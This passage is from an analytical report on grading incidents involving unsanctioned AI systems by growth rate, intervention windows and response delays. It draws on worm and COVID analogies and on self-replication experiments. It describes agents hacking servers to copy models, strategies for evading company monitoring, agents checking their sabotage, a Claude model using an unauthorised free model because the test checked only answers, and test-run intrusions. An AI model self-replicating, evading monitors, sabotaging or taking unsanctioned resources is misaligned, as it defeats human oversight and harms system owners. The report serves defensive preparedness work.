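Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, also gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. The first is a set of models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

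"Twice as fast" here means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which increases what it calls effective scale ninefold. At double the pace, the increase would be 81-fold. Incidents are measured by doubling time, which for effective scale would fall from 3.8 months to 1.9.

An earlier version could have been read as referring to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the wording in April. The difference is large. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest, which is three times their usual pace. Cotra similarly estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and says researchers might have to work about ten times faster to achieve it, because they also need chips for experiments and because new ideas get harder to find. Any grade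 based on the number of copies has a similar problem. Twice as many copies may get much less than twice as much done, especially if they all depend on the same scarce resource.

Both thresholds measure what a company's models can do for its research, and a model could meet either one without acting outside its authorization. OpenAI also lists an ability much closer to incident grading, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes surviving, making copies, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources to expand. But it is only a research category, and OpenAI sets no growth rate for it. The framework also defines severe harm by totals: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

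None of the incident scales and reporting laws described earlier uses doubling time. A scale that did would need its own thresholds, and its designers could not easily copy the developers' method of comparing progress with a baseline. Anthropic can use several generations of its own models as a baseline, but there is no comparable record of unsanctioned AI systems growing at a normal pace. The thresholds would probably have to be absolute, like the 10, 30 and 100 days above.

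### Advantages of a rate

Responders can use a growth rate to identify a dangerous system while it is still small. System B would reach Level 4 on the growth scale as soon as they had two reliable readings, when it might hold only $10,000. On the holdings scale, it would take about 30 days to reach that level.

Growth rates also avoid some pricing problems. The percentage growth in the number of hijacked servers is the same whether graders value a server at its rent or its purchase price. The choice does matter for a mixture of servers and cash, because it changes how much weight each one gets. Undercounting can also cancel out. If investigators can see only a tenth of a system's copies, their estimate of its size is ten times too low, but their estimate of its growth rate is correct as long as they keep seeing a tenth. Growth measured in the first days of an incident may be overstated, because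 investigators are usually finding a larger share of the system each day.

The most practical advantage of a growth rate is that it gives responders a target. In the reinvestment model, a system that grows by 3.33% a day without interference will shrink if responders remove more than 3.33% a day. A count of copies doesn't tell them how fast they have to work. A fall in the growth rate can also show that their measures are working long before the total has fallen much, if saturation isn't the cause.

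But a growth rate used alone exaggerates the importance of tiny systems. A system that goes from one copy to two in an hour has a doubling time of one hour, which would rank it above nearly every other incident. A growth scale therefore also needs a threshold on holdings, below which it does not apply.

### A rate as a forecast

The main objection to grading by growth rate is that the grade then depends on a forecast. Graders measure growth over the past few days or weeks, but they care about it because of what it implies for the weeks to come. According to this objection, severity depends on what a system has done or could do with what it has, so if two systems each control 100 servers and have done the same damage, their incidents are equally severe. Giving the faster-growing system a higher grade would count something that has not happened.

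Such forecasts are also hard to check. If a high grade leads defenders to shut a system down, nobody finds out whether it would have kept growing. Graders could overestimate the danger for years without being corrected.

In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document about its newest model, dated one day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can examine a released model far more easily than a forecast. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind,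 how much acceleration it expects or when.

The evidence for the acceleration already under way was not conclusive either. METR spent 11 weeks examining it and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though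 Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic allowed expectations to count because, as it acknowledges in its prospectus, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A benchmark result can only reflect research that has already taken place, so a company that waited for proof would make safety decisions too late. Similarly, by the time an AI system that is buying servers holds enough to prove that it is dangerous, defenders may no longer be able to stop it easily.

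Holdings also matter mainly for what they make possible later. If System A earned its $10 million and left it in an account, it has harmed nobody. A grader who gives it Level 4 is predicting that it could spend the money on something dangerous, such as more chips or people willing to help it. An idle copy on a disk is a concern because someone or something might start it. A grade based on holdings therefore involves a forecast too, even though it starts from a factual number.

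This reply is convincing for money and computing power, but less so when taking the resource is itself the harm. A hospital that loses its servers to a hijacker is harmed even if the hijacker never uses them. The forecast for System B also assumes more than the forecast for System A. It assumes that the system will keep growing and then use what it gains, rather than just use what it already has. That is another reason to leave growth rates out of a record of harm. For a grade meant to trigger a response, choosing between holdings and growth rate means choosing how far ahead to forecast.

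The four systems that started with 100 copies show how much that choice matters. After a week, they have between 123 and 127 copies, so a grader could use the initial growth rate without knowing which kind of growth it was. But after 90 days, one has 400 copies and another has 25,600.

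## How growth rate sets the time left to intervene

How far ahead a grader has to look depends on how soon the system could reach the critical level and how long responders need to stop it. If holdings grow at a steady percentage rate, a grader can calculate both the time left and how much the system will gain while responders prepare. The calculations for Systems A and B below are illustrative and don't come from a published proposal.

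### The intervention window

With a constant doubling time, holdings after *t* days equal present holdings × 2^(t / doubling time). Setting this equal to the critical level and solving for *t* gives the intervention window:

window = doubling time × log₂(critical level / present holdings)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. A system that holds an eighth of the critical level has three to go.

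Suppose the critical level is $1 billion. System A has $10 million and needs 6.6 doublings of 90 days each to reach it, which leaves about 598 days to intervene. System B has only $10,000 and needs 16.6 doublings, but each takes 3 days, which leaves about 50 days. B therefore reaches the critical level about 18 months before A. It overtakes A after about 31 days, when each holds about $12.7 million.

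During a response delay of D days, holdings multiply by 2^(D / doubling time). The table shows what the two systems would hold when countermeasures took effect.

| Response delay | Growth of A | Holdings of A | Growth of B | Holdings of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.06-fold | $10.6 million | 5-fold | $50,000 |
| 14 days | 1.11-fold | $11.1 million | 25-fold | $254,000 |
| 30 days | 1.26-fold | $12.6 million | 1,024-fold | $10.2 million |
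| 45 days | 1.41-fold | $14.1 million | 32,768-fold | $328 million |
| 60 days | 1.59-fold | $15.9 million | Over a million-fold | Past the critical level |

A duty officer with one response team and two incidents can use these figures to decide which to handle first. If the team needs 30 days for each incident and starts with A, B will pass the critical level on day 50, before the team finishes with it. If the team starts with B, it stops B at $10.2 million on day 30 and A at $15.9 million on day 60. But if each incident takes only 3 days, the order makes little difference, and the officer could reasonably start with A because it can do more damage in the meantime.

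### Growth rate against holdings

Doubling B's holdings from $10,000 to $20,000 would shorten its window by 3 days, because B would have one fewer doubling to go. Cutting its doubling time from 3 days to 1.5 would shorten the window by half, or 25 days, because every remaining doubling would take half as long.

The same comparison works for small changes. Using the growth rate r, the window is

window = ln(critical level / present holdings) / r

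A 1% rise in the growth rate r shortens the window by about 1%, while a 1% rise in holdings shortens it by about 1% of 1/r. The rise in growth rate therefore has the larger effect whenever ln(critical level / present holdings) is greater than 1, or when holdings are below 1/e (about 37%) of the critical level. For B, a 1% rise in growth rate shortens the window by about 12 hours, and a 1% rise in holdings shortens it by about one hour. With a critical level of $1 billion, the two effects are equal when holdings reach $368 million, which would not happen for B until day 45.

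Measurement errors follow the same pattern. If B holds $100,000, ten times what the grader thinks, the true window is 10 days shorter than the estimate. The grader would be off by the same amount after estimating the doubling time at 3 days when it was 2.4.

This result compares equal percentage changes, but real incidents may not differ that way. If every unsanctioned system doubled in about the same time, holdings would determine which one reached the critical level first. Holdings also matter more as a system nears that level. A system that has $900 million and doubles every 90 days leaves only 14 days to intervene.

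### When nobody knows the critical level

The $1 billion figure is invented, and nobody can say with confidence what the real figure would be. But the time left to intervene depends on the logarithm of that figure, so even a very large error has a limited effect.

| Critical level | Window for A | Window for B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 299 days | 40 days |
| $1 billion | 598 days | 50 days |
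| $10 billion | 897 days | 60 days |
| $1 trillion | 1,495 days | 80 days |

Raising the critical level 10,000-fold, from $100 million to $1 trillion, only doubles the time left to intervene against B. B reaches the critical level before A in every row, and the order would change only if the critical level were below $12.7 million, the point at which B overtakes A. A grader can therefore often tell which of two systems is more urgent without knowing the critical level.

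The grader can't tell whether a response will arrive in time. A response to B that takes 65 days is fast enough if the critical level is $1 trillion but too slow if it is $1 billion. The critical level may also differ between systems. If A's money gave it unusually good access to the people who would have to shut it down, its critical level might be $11 million, which it would reach in 12 days. The ministry's logistics agent might be past its critical level on the first day.

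Defenders can try to raise the critical level. Gruetzemacher recommends measures that would make recovery very costly rather than impossible, such as physical switches for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly and hardware that requires cryptographic authorization before autonomous systems can operate. Raising the critical level tenfold would give defenders 10 more days against B, while halving B's growth rate would give them 50 more.

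### When the growth rate changes

All of these windows are accurate only if the doubling time stays constant. If the critical level is 2,000 copies, the formula gives a window of 90 days for each of the four systems that had 100 copies and an apparent doubling time of 21 days. Only the exponential system reaches that level in 90 days. The faster-than-exponential system takes 63 days and the linear one takes 570, while the logistic system never reaches it because it levels off at 1,000 copies. A grader would therefore have to recalculate the window with each new reading.

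The number of copies can change the growth rate. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI agents that tries to add members, such as by running more agents on stolen credentials or hijacked computers. In each interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members, and a successful attempt adds κ new members for each existing one. If agents work alone and each succeeds with probability *q*, the population grows by a fraction κq − μ per interval, whatever its size. Growth is then exponential and the window formula applies.

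If the agents collaborate, their probability of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents N. If, for illustration, κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the population breaks even when 20% of attempts succeed. A population of ten agents that succeed 10% of the time will shrink by 5% per interval. A population of a hundred that succeed 40% of the time will grow by 10%, even though no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, in which a population must exceed a certain size to grow and otherwise dies out.

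A grader who saw the ten agents dwindling would conclude that they would never reach the critical level, but might be wrong if the agents joined another group. Above the takeoff threshold, growth speeds up as the population expands, so the true window is shorter than the formula gives. This threshold is different from the critical level, since defenders might still be able to stop a population that had begun to grow. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't use it to predict real populations. They also assume that agents disappear at a constant rate, although a large group may be easier to detect. Still, the model gives graders a good reason to count copies even when they care mostly about growth.

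### Computer worms

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human help, are a test case for how response delay and growth rate interact. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have had to react to contain it.

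The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second. These figures imply that an infected machine would at first find a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, and that the number of infections would double about every 14 minutes. Growth slowed once few vulnerable machines remained uninfected.

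Moore and colleagues defined reaction time as the time needed to detect malicious activity, send the information to all participating machines and activate the countermeasure. They compared two countermeasures:

- Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines that defenders have identified as infected. Defenders have to identify each new infection separately.
- Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's recognizable code. Once defenders have that signature, they can stop every copy.

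To keep infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours, blacklisting had to work within 20 minutes, before a typical infected machine had infected another. Content filtering could take up to 2 hours. The window formula gives a similar figure for filtering, about 2 hours and 43 minutes, which is the time needed for the 11.8 doublings from one machine to 1% of 360,000. The simulation's limit is stricter partly because Moore and colleagues required containment to succeed in 95% of simulated outbreaks, including ones that spread faster than average.

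Faster worms left less time to intervene. According to a slide from CAIDA, an internet research group, keeping a worm of Code-Red's speed to 10% of vulnerable machines required blacklisting in less than 25 minutes or filtering in less than 3 hours. Moore and colleagues found that for a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, ten times Code-Red's rate, the limits fell to 3 minutes for blacklisting and 18 minutes for filtering. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to work within 2 minutes. These limits roughly match the formula, which implies that a worm growing ten times as fast should leave a tenth of the time.

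Chance also affected how fast outbreaks spread. After four hours, an average outbreak had infected 55% of vulnerable machines, but the 95th-percentile outbreak had infected 80%, only because the worm happened to find several victims early. On the model's growth curve, that luck equalled a head start of about 25 minutes, or nearly two doublings. Moore and colleagues advise against designing defences for the average case, and the same advice applies to an AI system that starts with only a few copies.

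A fast reaction was also not enough. The limits above assume that every machine takes part in the defence. When only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, however quickly the providers reacted. An AI system with copies at one uncooperative cloud provider might survive in the same way.

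Code-Red exploited one known flaw and used the same code everywhere, so a single signature could stop it. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), AI agents could find weaknesses in systems they had not seen before, adapt to avoid detection and persist while defenders responded. Filtering would then be much less useful, and Moore and colleagues note that it would be no better than blacklisting if every copy of a worm needed its own signature. Defenders against AI might therefore have to meet the stricter limit for blacklisting, relative to the system's growth rate.

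But Code-Red was tiny and started spreading from each new machine immediately. An AI agent needs a model, enough computing power to run it and a working connection to its tools. Crawley and Tanaka count a new member only when it is active and can help to add others, so weights copied to a disk don't qualify. An AI population that needed all this for each new member would probably double far more slowly than every 14 minutes. Faster growth would still leave less time to react, but the specific limits in minutes wouldn't apply to AI agents.

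### COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 epidemic, people underestimated growth and couldn't see the results of their actions for days. Most of the influential early estimates, based mainly on Chinese data, put the doubling time at 5 to 7 days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days before strong restrictions began, with estimates ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Hospital and intensive-care admissions in Italy grew about as fast, so increased testing was unlikely to explain the result.

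Pellis and colleagues also measured how long it took for an intervention to show up in the data. At the time, countries such as Britain mostly tested people who needed hospital treatment. A newly infected person took about 5 days on average to develop symptoms, and in Britain about another 5 to reach hospital. A measure that stopped infections today would therefore not visibly affect case numbers for at least 9 days in most places. After Britain told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, daily cases kept doubling every 3 days for another 9 days, an increase of about eightfold.

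The growth rate made a large difference to planning. With a doubling time of 6 days, cases would have risen only 2.8-fold in those 9 days. Pellis and colleagues presented the 3-day estimate to British government advisers on 20 March, when the official consensus was 5 to 6 days, and the government's scientific advisory group quickly revised its figures. They also calculated that doubling hospital capacity would provide only 3 more days. Likewise, doubling an unsanctioned system's critical level adds one doubling time to the time left to intervene.

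The paper argues that officials paid too much attention to the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and no controls are in place. Officials can use R₀ to work out what share of infections a policy must prevent, but not how quickly it must do so. Two epidemics with the same R₀ can grow at very different speeds if one has a shorter interval between infections. An incident grade based on how many new copies each copy of an AI eventually makes would have the same defect.

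The 9 days differ slightly from a response delay as defined here, because a lockdown may start preventing infections on its first day, even though officials can't see the effect until later. Delayed feedback becomes dangerous if officials wait for results before trying something stronger. If each attempt to stop System B took 14 days to carry out and assess, defenders would have time for three attempts. If all three failed, B would hold $164 million by the end of the third, on day 42.

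Getting results sooner can partly make up for a poor forecast. In *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023) simulated policies that tightened or relaxed restrictions according to recent data. The policies controlled the epidemic across a wide range of assumptions, with R₀ from 1.04 to 5.18. Policies based on test results with a 2-day delay led to fewer infections and lighter restrictions on average than policies based on hospital numbers with a 14-day delay. However, the simulations assume that the strictest measures can always stop the spread, and responders can't rely on that with an AI system once its holdings approach the critical level.

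AI defenders have more control over the detection delay than epidemiologists did. A company can detect an incident sooner by monitoring its agents in real time, whereas nobody could make the virus produce symptoms sooner. But epidemiologists had data from thousands of cases in many countries, and the virus did not change its behaviour to mislead them. Investigators of an AI incident may have only a handful of readings on one system, which could slow down, hide some of its copies or change its methods after noticing a countermeasure.

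### Detection, verification, decision and action

Response delay includes the time taken to detect an incident, verify what it is, decide what to do and act. Gruetzemacher's framework has similar stages, adapted from standard guidance on computer security incidents. If the stages happen one after another, the total delay is the sum of their durations, and the total growth factor is the product of the growth factors for each stage. The table uses invented durations for System B, measured from the start of the incident.

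| Stage | Duration | Holdings of B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 days | $40,000 |
| Verification | 3 days | $80,000 |
| Decision | 2 days | $127,000 |
| Action | 3 days | $254,000 |

Saving three days at any stage would halve the final amount. Responders should therefore start with whichever stage they can shorten most cheaply.

Detection may take the longest. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that current detection methods rely on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in tests, and people can run open-source models where nobody is monitoring them. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before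 anyone detects the risk.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examined several cases from 2026 in which AI agents attacked real systems during tests, including the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of these cases. Anthropic discovered three intrusions by its Claude models when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs in late July, and the earliest dated from April. Those agents were trying to complete test exercises and did not go on expanding, but an agent that doubled its holdings every 3 days could have reached almost any critical level between April and late July.

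Verification is hard when an AI system's activity resembles an attack by people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's top security advisers. In the scenario, an unknown attacker had killed 26 people in Los Angeles with a cyberattack. Participants wanted to prepare for war if China was responsible, but to work with China to lock down networks if AI agents were acting on their own. They couldn't do both, so they needed to identify the attacker first. They didn't learn that it was AI agents until the second half of the exercise, set a week later, and by then the agents had spread around the world.

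The designers wrote that week into the scenario, so it doesn't measure how long verification takes. More usefully, participants identified some actions worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Responders can begin these before verification is complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the stages of a response can overlap, and that automatic limits can take effect at a warning sign before anyone understands the problem.

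Decisions take longer when nobody has agreed beforehand on what would justify an emergency response. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for such a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments, and had to verify the information, coordinate with one another and choose a proportionate response. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. After another exercise in June, the institute concluded from both that existing monitoring and response mechanisms lag well behind what AI systems can do.

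Officials in Europe had the same difficulty. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The scenario involved criminals misusing an AI model, not a model acting without authorization, but officials would face the same question in both cases. These exercises show where time is likely to be lost, but none measured the delay in hours or days. A grader would need timed drills or records of real incidents to estimate it.

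A clear threshold is useful only if someone can act on it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the technical ability to stop an AI system provides little protection unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use it. In the RAND exercises, participants doubted that the US government could shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and infrastructure on a large scale, partly because many private companies, some of them abroad, would have to cooperate. After Code-Red, most affected machines remained vulnerable for 16 days, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks.

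Automatic circuit breakers remove most of the time spent verifying an incident and deciding how to respond. They may be the only countermeasure quick enough if, as Gruetzemacher warns, an incident develops faster than people can make decisions. A slower countermeasure can also help if something else reduces growth first. Moore and colleagues cite a proposal to limit how often each computer can connect to new machines. If everyone adopted it, this limit could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten. The worm would still grow exponentially, but defenders would have up to ten times as long to stop it.

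*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers actions that are instantaneous and irreversible. A monitoring system can detect such an action only when it happens, so even a tiny delay is too long, and only prevention can reduce the risk. If an action takes longer to complete than the monitor takes to react, defenders may be able to stop it. An agent that needs an hour to upload stolen model weights to a public website leaves them some time, but shutting down the agent will not get the file back once other people have downloaded it.

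## How fast AI systems can accumulate resources

A grader needs a growth rate to calculate an intervention window, and System B's three-day doubling time is only an invented example. Evidence about real AI systems comes mostly from tests in which researchers asked agents to do one part of the work, such as copying a model to another machine or earning money. Some of these tasks have become much easier for AI since 2025. It is much less clear how fast a system could grow if it had to find its own targets while people were trying to shut it down.

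### Tests of self-replication

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five AI models on *RepliBench*, the British government's 2025 suite of 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions of the tasks. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so if attempts are independent, a score of 50% means that a single attempt succeeds only about 7% of the time. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

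UK AISI explains that a model that can't do all the tasks in the suite probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes every one might still fail when it has to do them in sequence. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although no model spontaneously tried to replicate during the institute's tests.

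That paper, published in May 2026 by the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested hacking and copying together. In each of more than 1,000 runs, an agent working without help had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software onto the server, and get the copy to answer requests. The table shows how six of the models did against the first target. Two of the six are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

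| Agent | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Only nine months separate Opus 4 from Opus 4.6. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Opus 4.6's 81% score therefore measures how well it can install another model on a hacked server. To copy itself, a Claude model would first have to steal its own weights.

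In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next server. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The model runs on a single A100, an AI chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B needs two of the faster H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

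In a separate set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell along the chain, from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The servers had different weaknesses, so the decline doesn't show that copies are less capable than the original. At the second and third servers, the agents gained full control more than 90% of the time. They most often failed at the next step, starting a separate agent to do the copying.

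### From one copy to net growth

In the experiment, only the newest copy in the chain attacked anything, so the total grew linearly, from one to four, one copy at a time. The experiment can't support a forecast that one copy would become more than 100 million within a day, which assumes that every copy makes another every 54 minutes.

The researchers had also chosen the targets, and they gave the agent each server's address. Every server had chips that could run the model, a single weakness that was easy to exploit, and no defensive software. On the open internet, according to the paper, the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable.

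The illustrative calculation below assumes that one attack in three succeeds, as with Qwen3.6-27B, and that defenders remove 10% of copies per day, so the average copy lasts ten days. The ten-day lifetime is a guess based on the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which the security firm Mandiant put at 10 days in 2024.

| Each copy finds a suitable server every | New copies per existing copy per day | Net growth per day | Result |
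|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.333 | +23.3% | Doubles in 3 days |
| 3 days | 0.111 | +1.1% | Doubles in 62 days |
| 10 days | 0.033 | −6.7% | Halves in 10 days |
| 30 days | 0.011 | −8.9% | Halves in 8 days |

Every row has the same success rate, but the first population grows as fast as System B and the last is dying out. Cutting the copying time from an hour to a minute would barely change any row, because the copies spend nearly all their time searching.

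A system that rented its servers instead of hijacking them would also need income, as in the reinvestment model. At $1 to $2 an hour, even the small Qwen model costs $24 to $48 a day to run, and the system would have to earn more than that to save for another copy.

The removal rate is a guess too, and experts disagree about how easily defenders would notice the copying. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be very conspicuous. But according to the Palisade paper, large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and its agents copied the files in several ways. Both could be right, because a transfer that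 stands out at an accounting firm might look normal at an AI company, which is also more likely to have the necessary chips.

### A worm on a test network

A newer experiment did let copies spread in parallel. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines in 15 runs of seven days each. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip, and it worked out a separate attack for each machine. By the end of a run, it had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average.

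The worm was designed to install the model only on hacked machines with a suitable chip. Copies on other machines would send their requests to those machines. This would avoid many of the large transfers that O'Reilly expects defenders to notice. It also makes a count of copies misleading, because only 5 of the 33 machines were designated as having such chips, and most of the copies would have stopped working if defenders had cut them off from those 5.

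Going from one machine to about 21 in a week is 4.4 doublings, or one every 1.6 days. That rate would put the worm at Level 4 on the growth scale. But Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first and then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. One more doubling would have required more machines than the network had. The linear phase may be partly explained by how the researchers supplied computing power. To run several experiments at once, they served all the copies from a common pool of chips, so a new copy added no computing power.

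Because of the pool, the worm also did not have to install its model during the main runs, so the recorded spread may be faster than a real attacker could achieve. In a separate test with physical chips, full installation succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

Conditions were otherwise very favourable to the worm, since every machine had at least one weakness and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Defenders could still stop such a worm from spreading by dividing up the network, isolating infected machines, revoking stolen credentials and installing security updates.

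One result suggests that saturation might be less of a limit than it was for Code-Red, which depended on a single flaw. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public only after the model was trained. Using published advisories, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can do this gets new targets whenever someone announces a flaw, and can attack them until their owners fix it.

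### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent working inside an AI company has less need to search for chips, because its job may already give it access to some. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered agents of this kind and found that a small rogue deployment was plausible. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had both the motive and the ability to start one. Agents often work under a computing budget, so one might want extra computing power simply to finish a hard task, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains.

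For the study, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude model. Rein found that an agent could probably get enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. Keeping it would be harder, because the agent would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant, and Rein estimated that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most. To set up elsewhere, the agent would also need its own weights, and at Anthropic and OpenAI two people have to approve access to those.

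The agents were also poor at long-term planning. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In other tests, agents drew attention to themselves by checking whether their sabotage had worked. A rogue deployment would have to avoid such mistakes for weeks, since a single one could lead investigators to all of its copies.

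The agents also showed little ability to cover their own costs. Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. But a system with no income can still run on money it already has. At $1 to $2 an hour, $5,000 would keep the small Qwen model running for between 104 and 208 days. A grade based only on growth would not reflect that, while a grade based on holdings would at least count the money.

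Four runs of four days are a small sample, and many human businesses also make nothing in their first week. AI companies have released more capable models since then, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become more plausible soon. It would be unwise to assume that an unsanctioned system in December 2026 would still earn nothing.

### Acquisitions that have already happened

AI agents have already obtained resources that nobody meant them to have. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to solve a problem with help from an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it had been given was out of credit. The agent reasoned that the test would check only its answers, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. It gained a small amount of computing power, used it for the task and did not seek more.

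The Claude agents behind the three intrusions that Anthropic discovered in July did not keep expanding either. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That shows more persistence, but not necessarily growth. To establish proportional growth, investigators would need several counts of what the agents held and evidence that earlier gains had helped produce later ones.

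The free model and the Claude intrusions fit neither the linear nor the exponential pattern. In each case, an agent took what seemed useful for its task and had no use for more resources afterwards. This is mildly reassuring about agents with limited tasks, but offers little reassurance about an agent told to earn as much money as possible, because no amount would complete its task.

### A forecast of one million rogue AIs

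The main actors in *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario published on the forum LessWrong, are AI agents instructed to earn money. The scenario follows *AI 2027*, a well-known story about the arrival of superintelligence, until mid-2026, then diverges. In this version, somebody releases the weights of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help. About 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026 and about 1 million by April 2027.

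A tenfold increase in five months is 3.3 doublings of about 45 days each, or net growth of 1.5% a day. This doubling time is half as long as System A's but 15 times as long as System B's. The whole population would get only Level 2 on the growth scale.

If the number of rogue AIs also doubled every 45 days between June and November, there were about 10,000 at the start. Otherwise, the first wave grew faster and then slowed. The scenario suggests how either could happen, since many people release the model at about the same time and governments need a few months to respond.

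Its growth depends on several assumptions about money and enforcement. In November, 70% of the rogue AIs exist to earn money, legally or illegally, and they spend most of it on more computing power. Many begin with funds from their owners. Another 20% work in cyberwarfare with state support, 7% have miscellaneous aims and 3% are deliberately destructive. Governments go after the most harmful ones first. They can't remove all the others without closing most data centres, which would cost too much. In 2027, cloud providers have to check their customers' identities thoroughly, but many of the AIs get around the checks.

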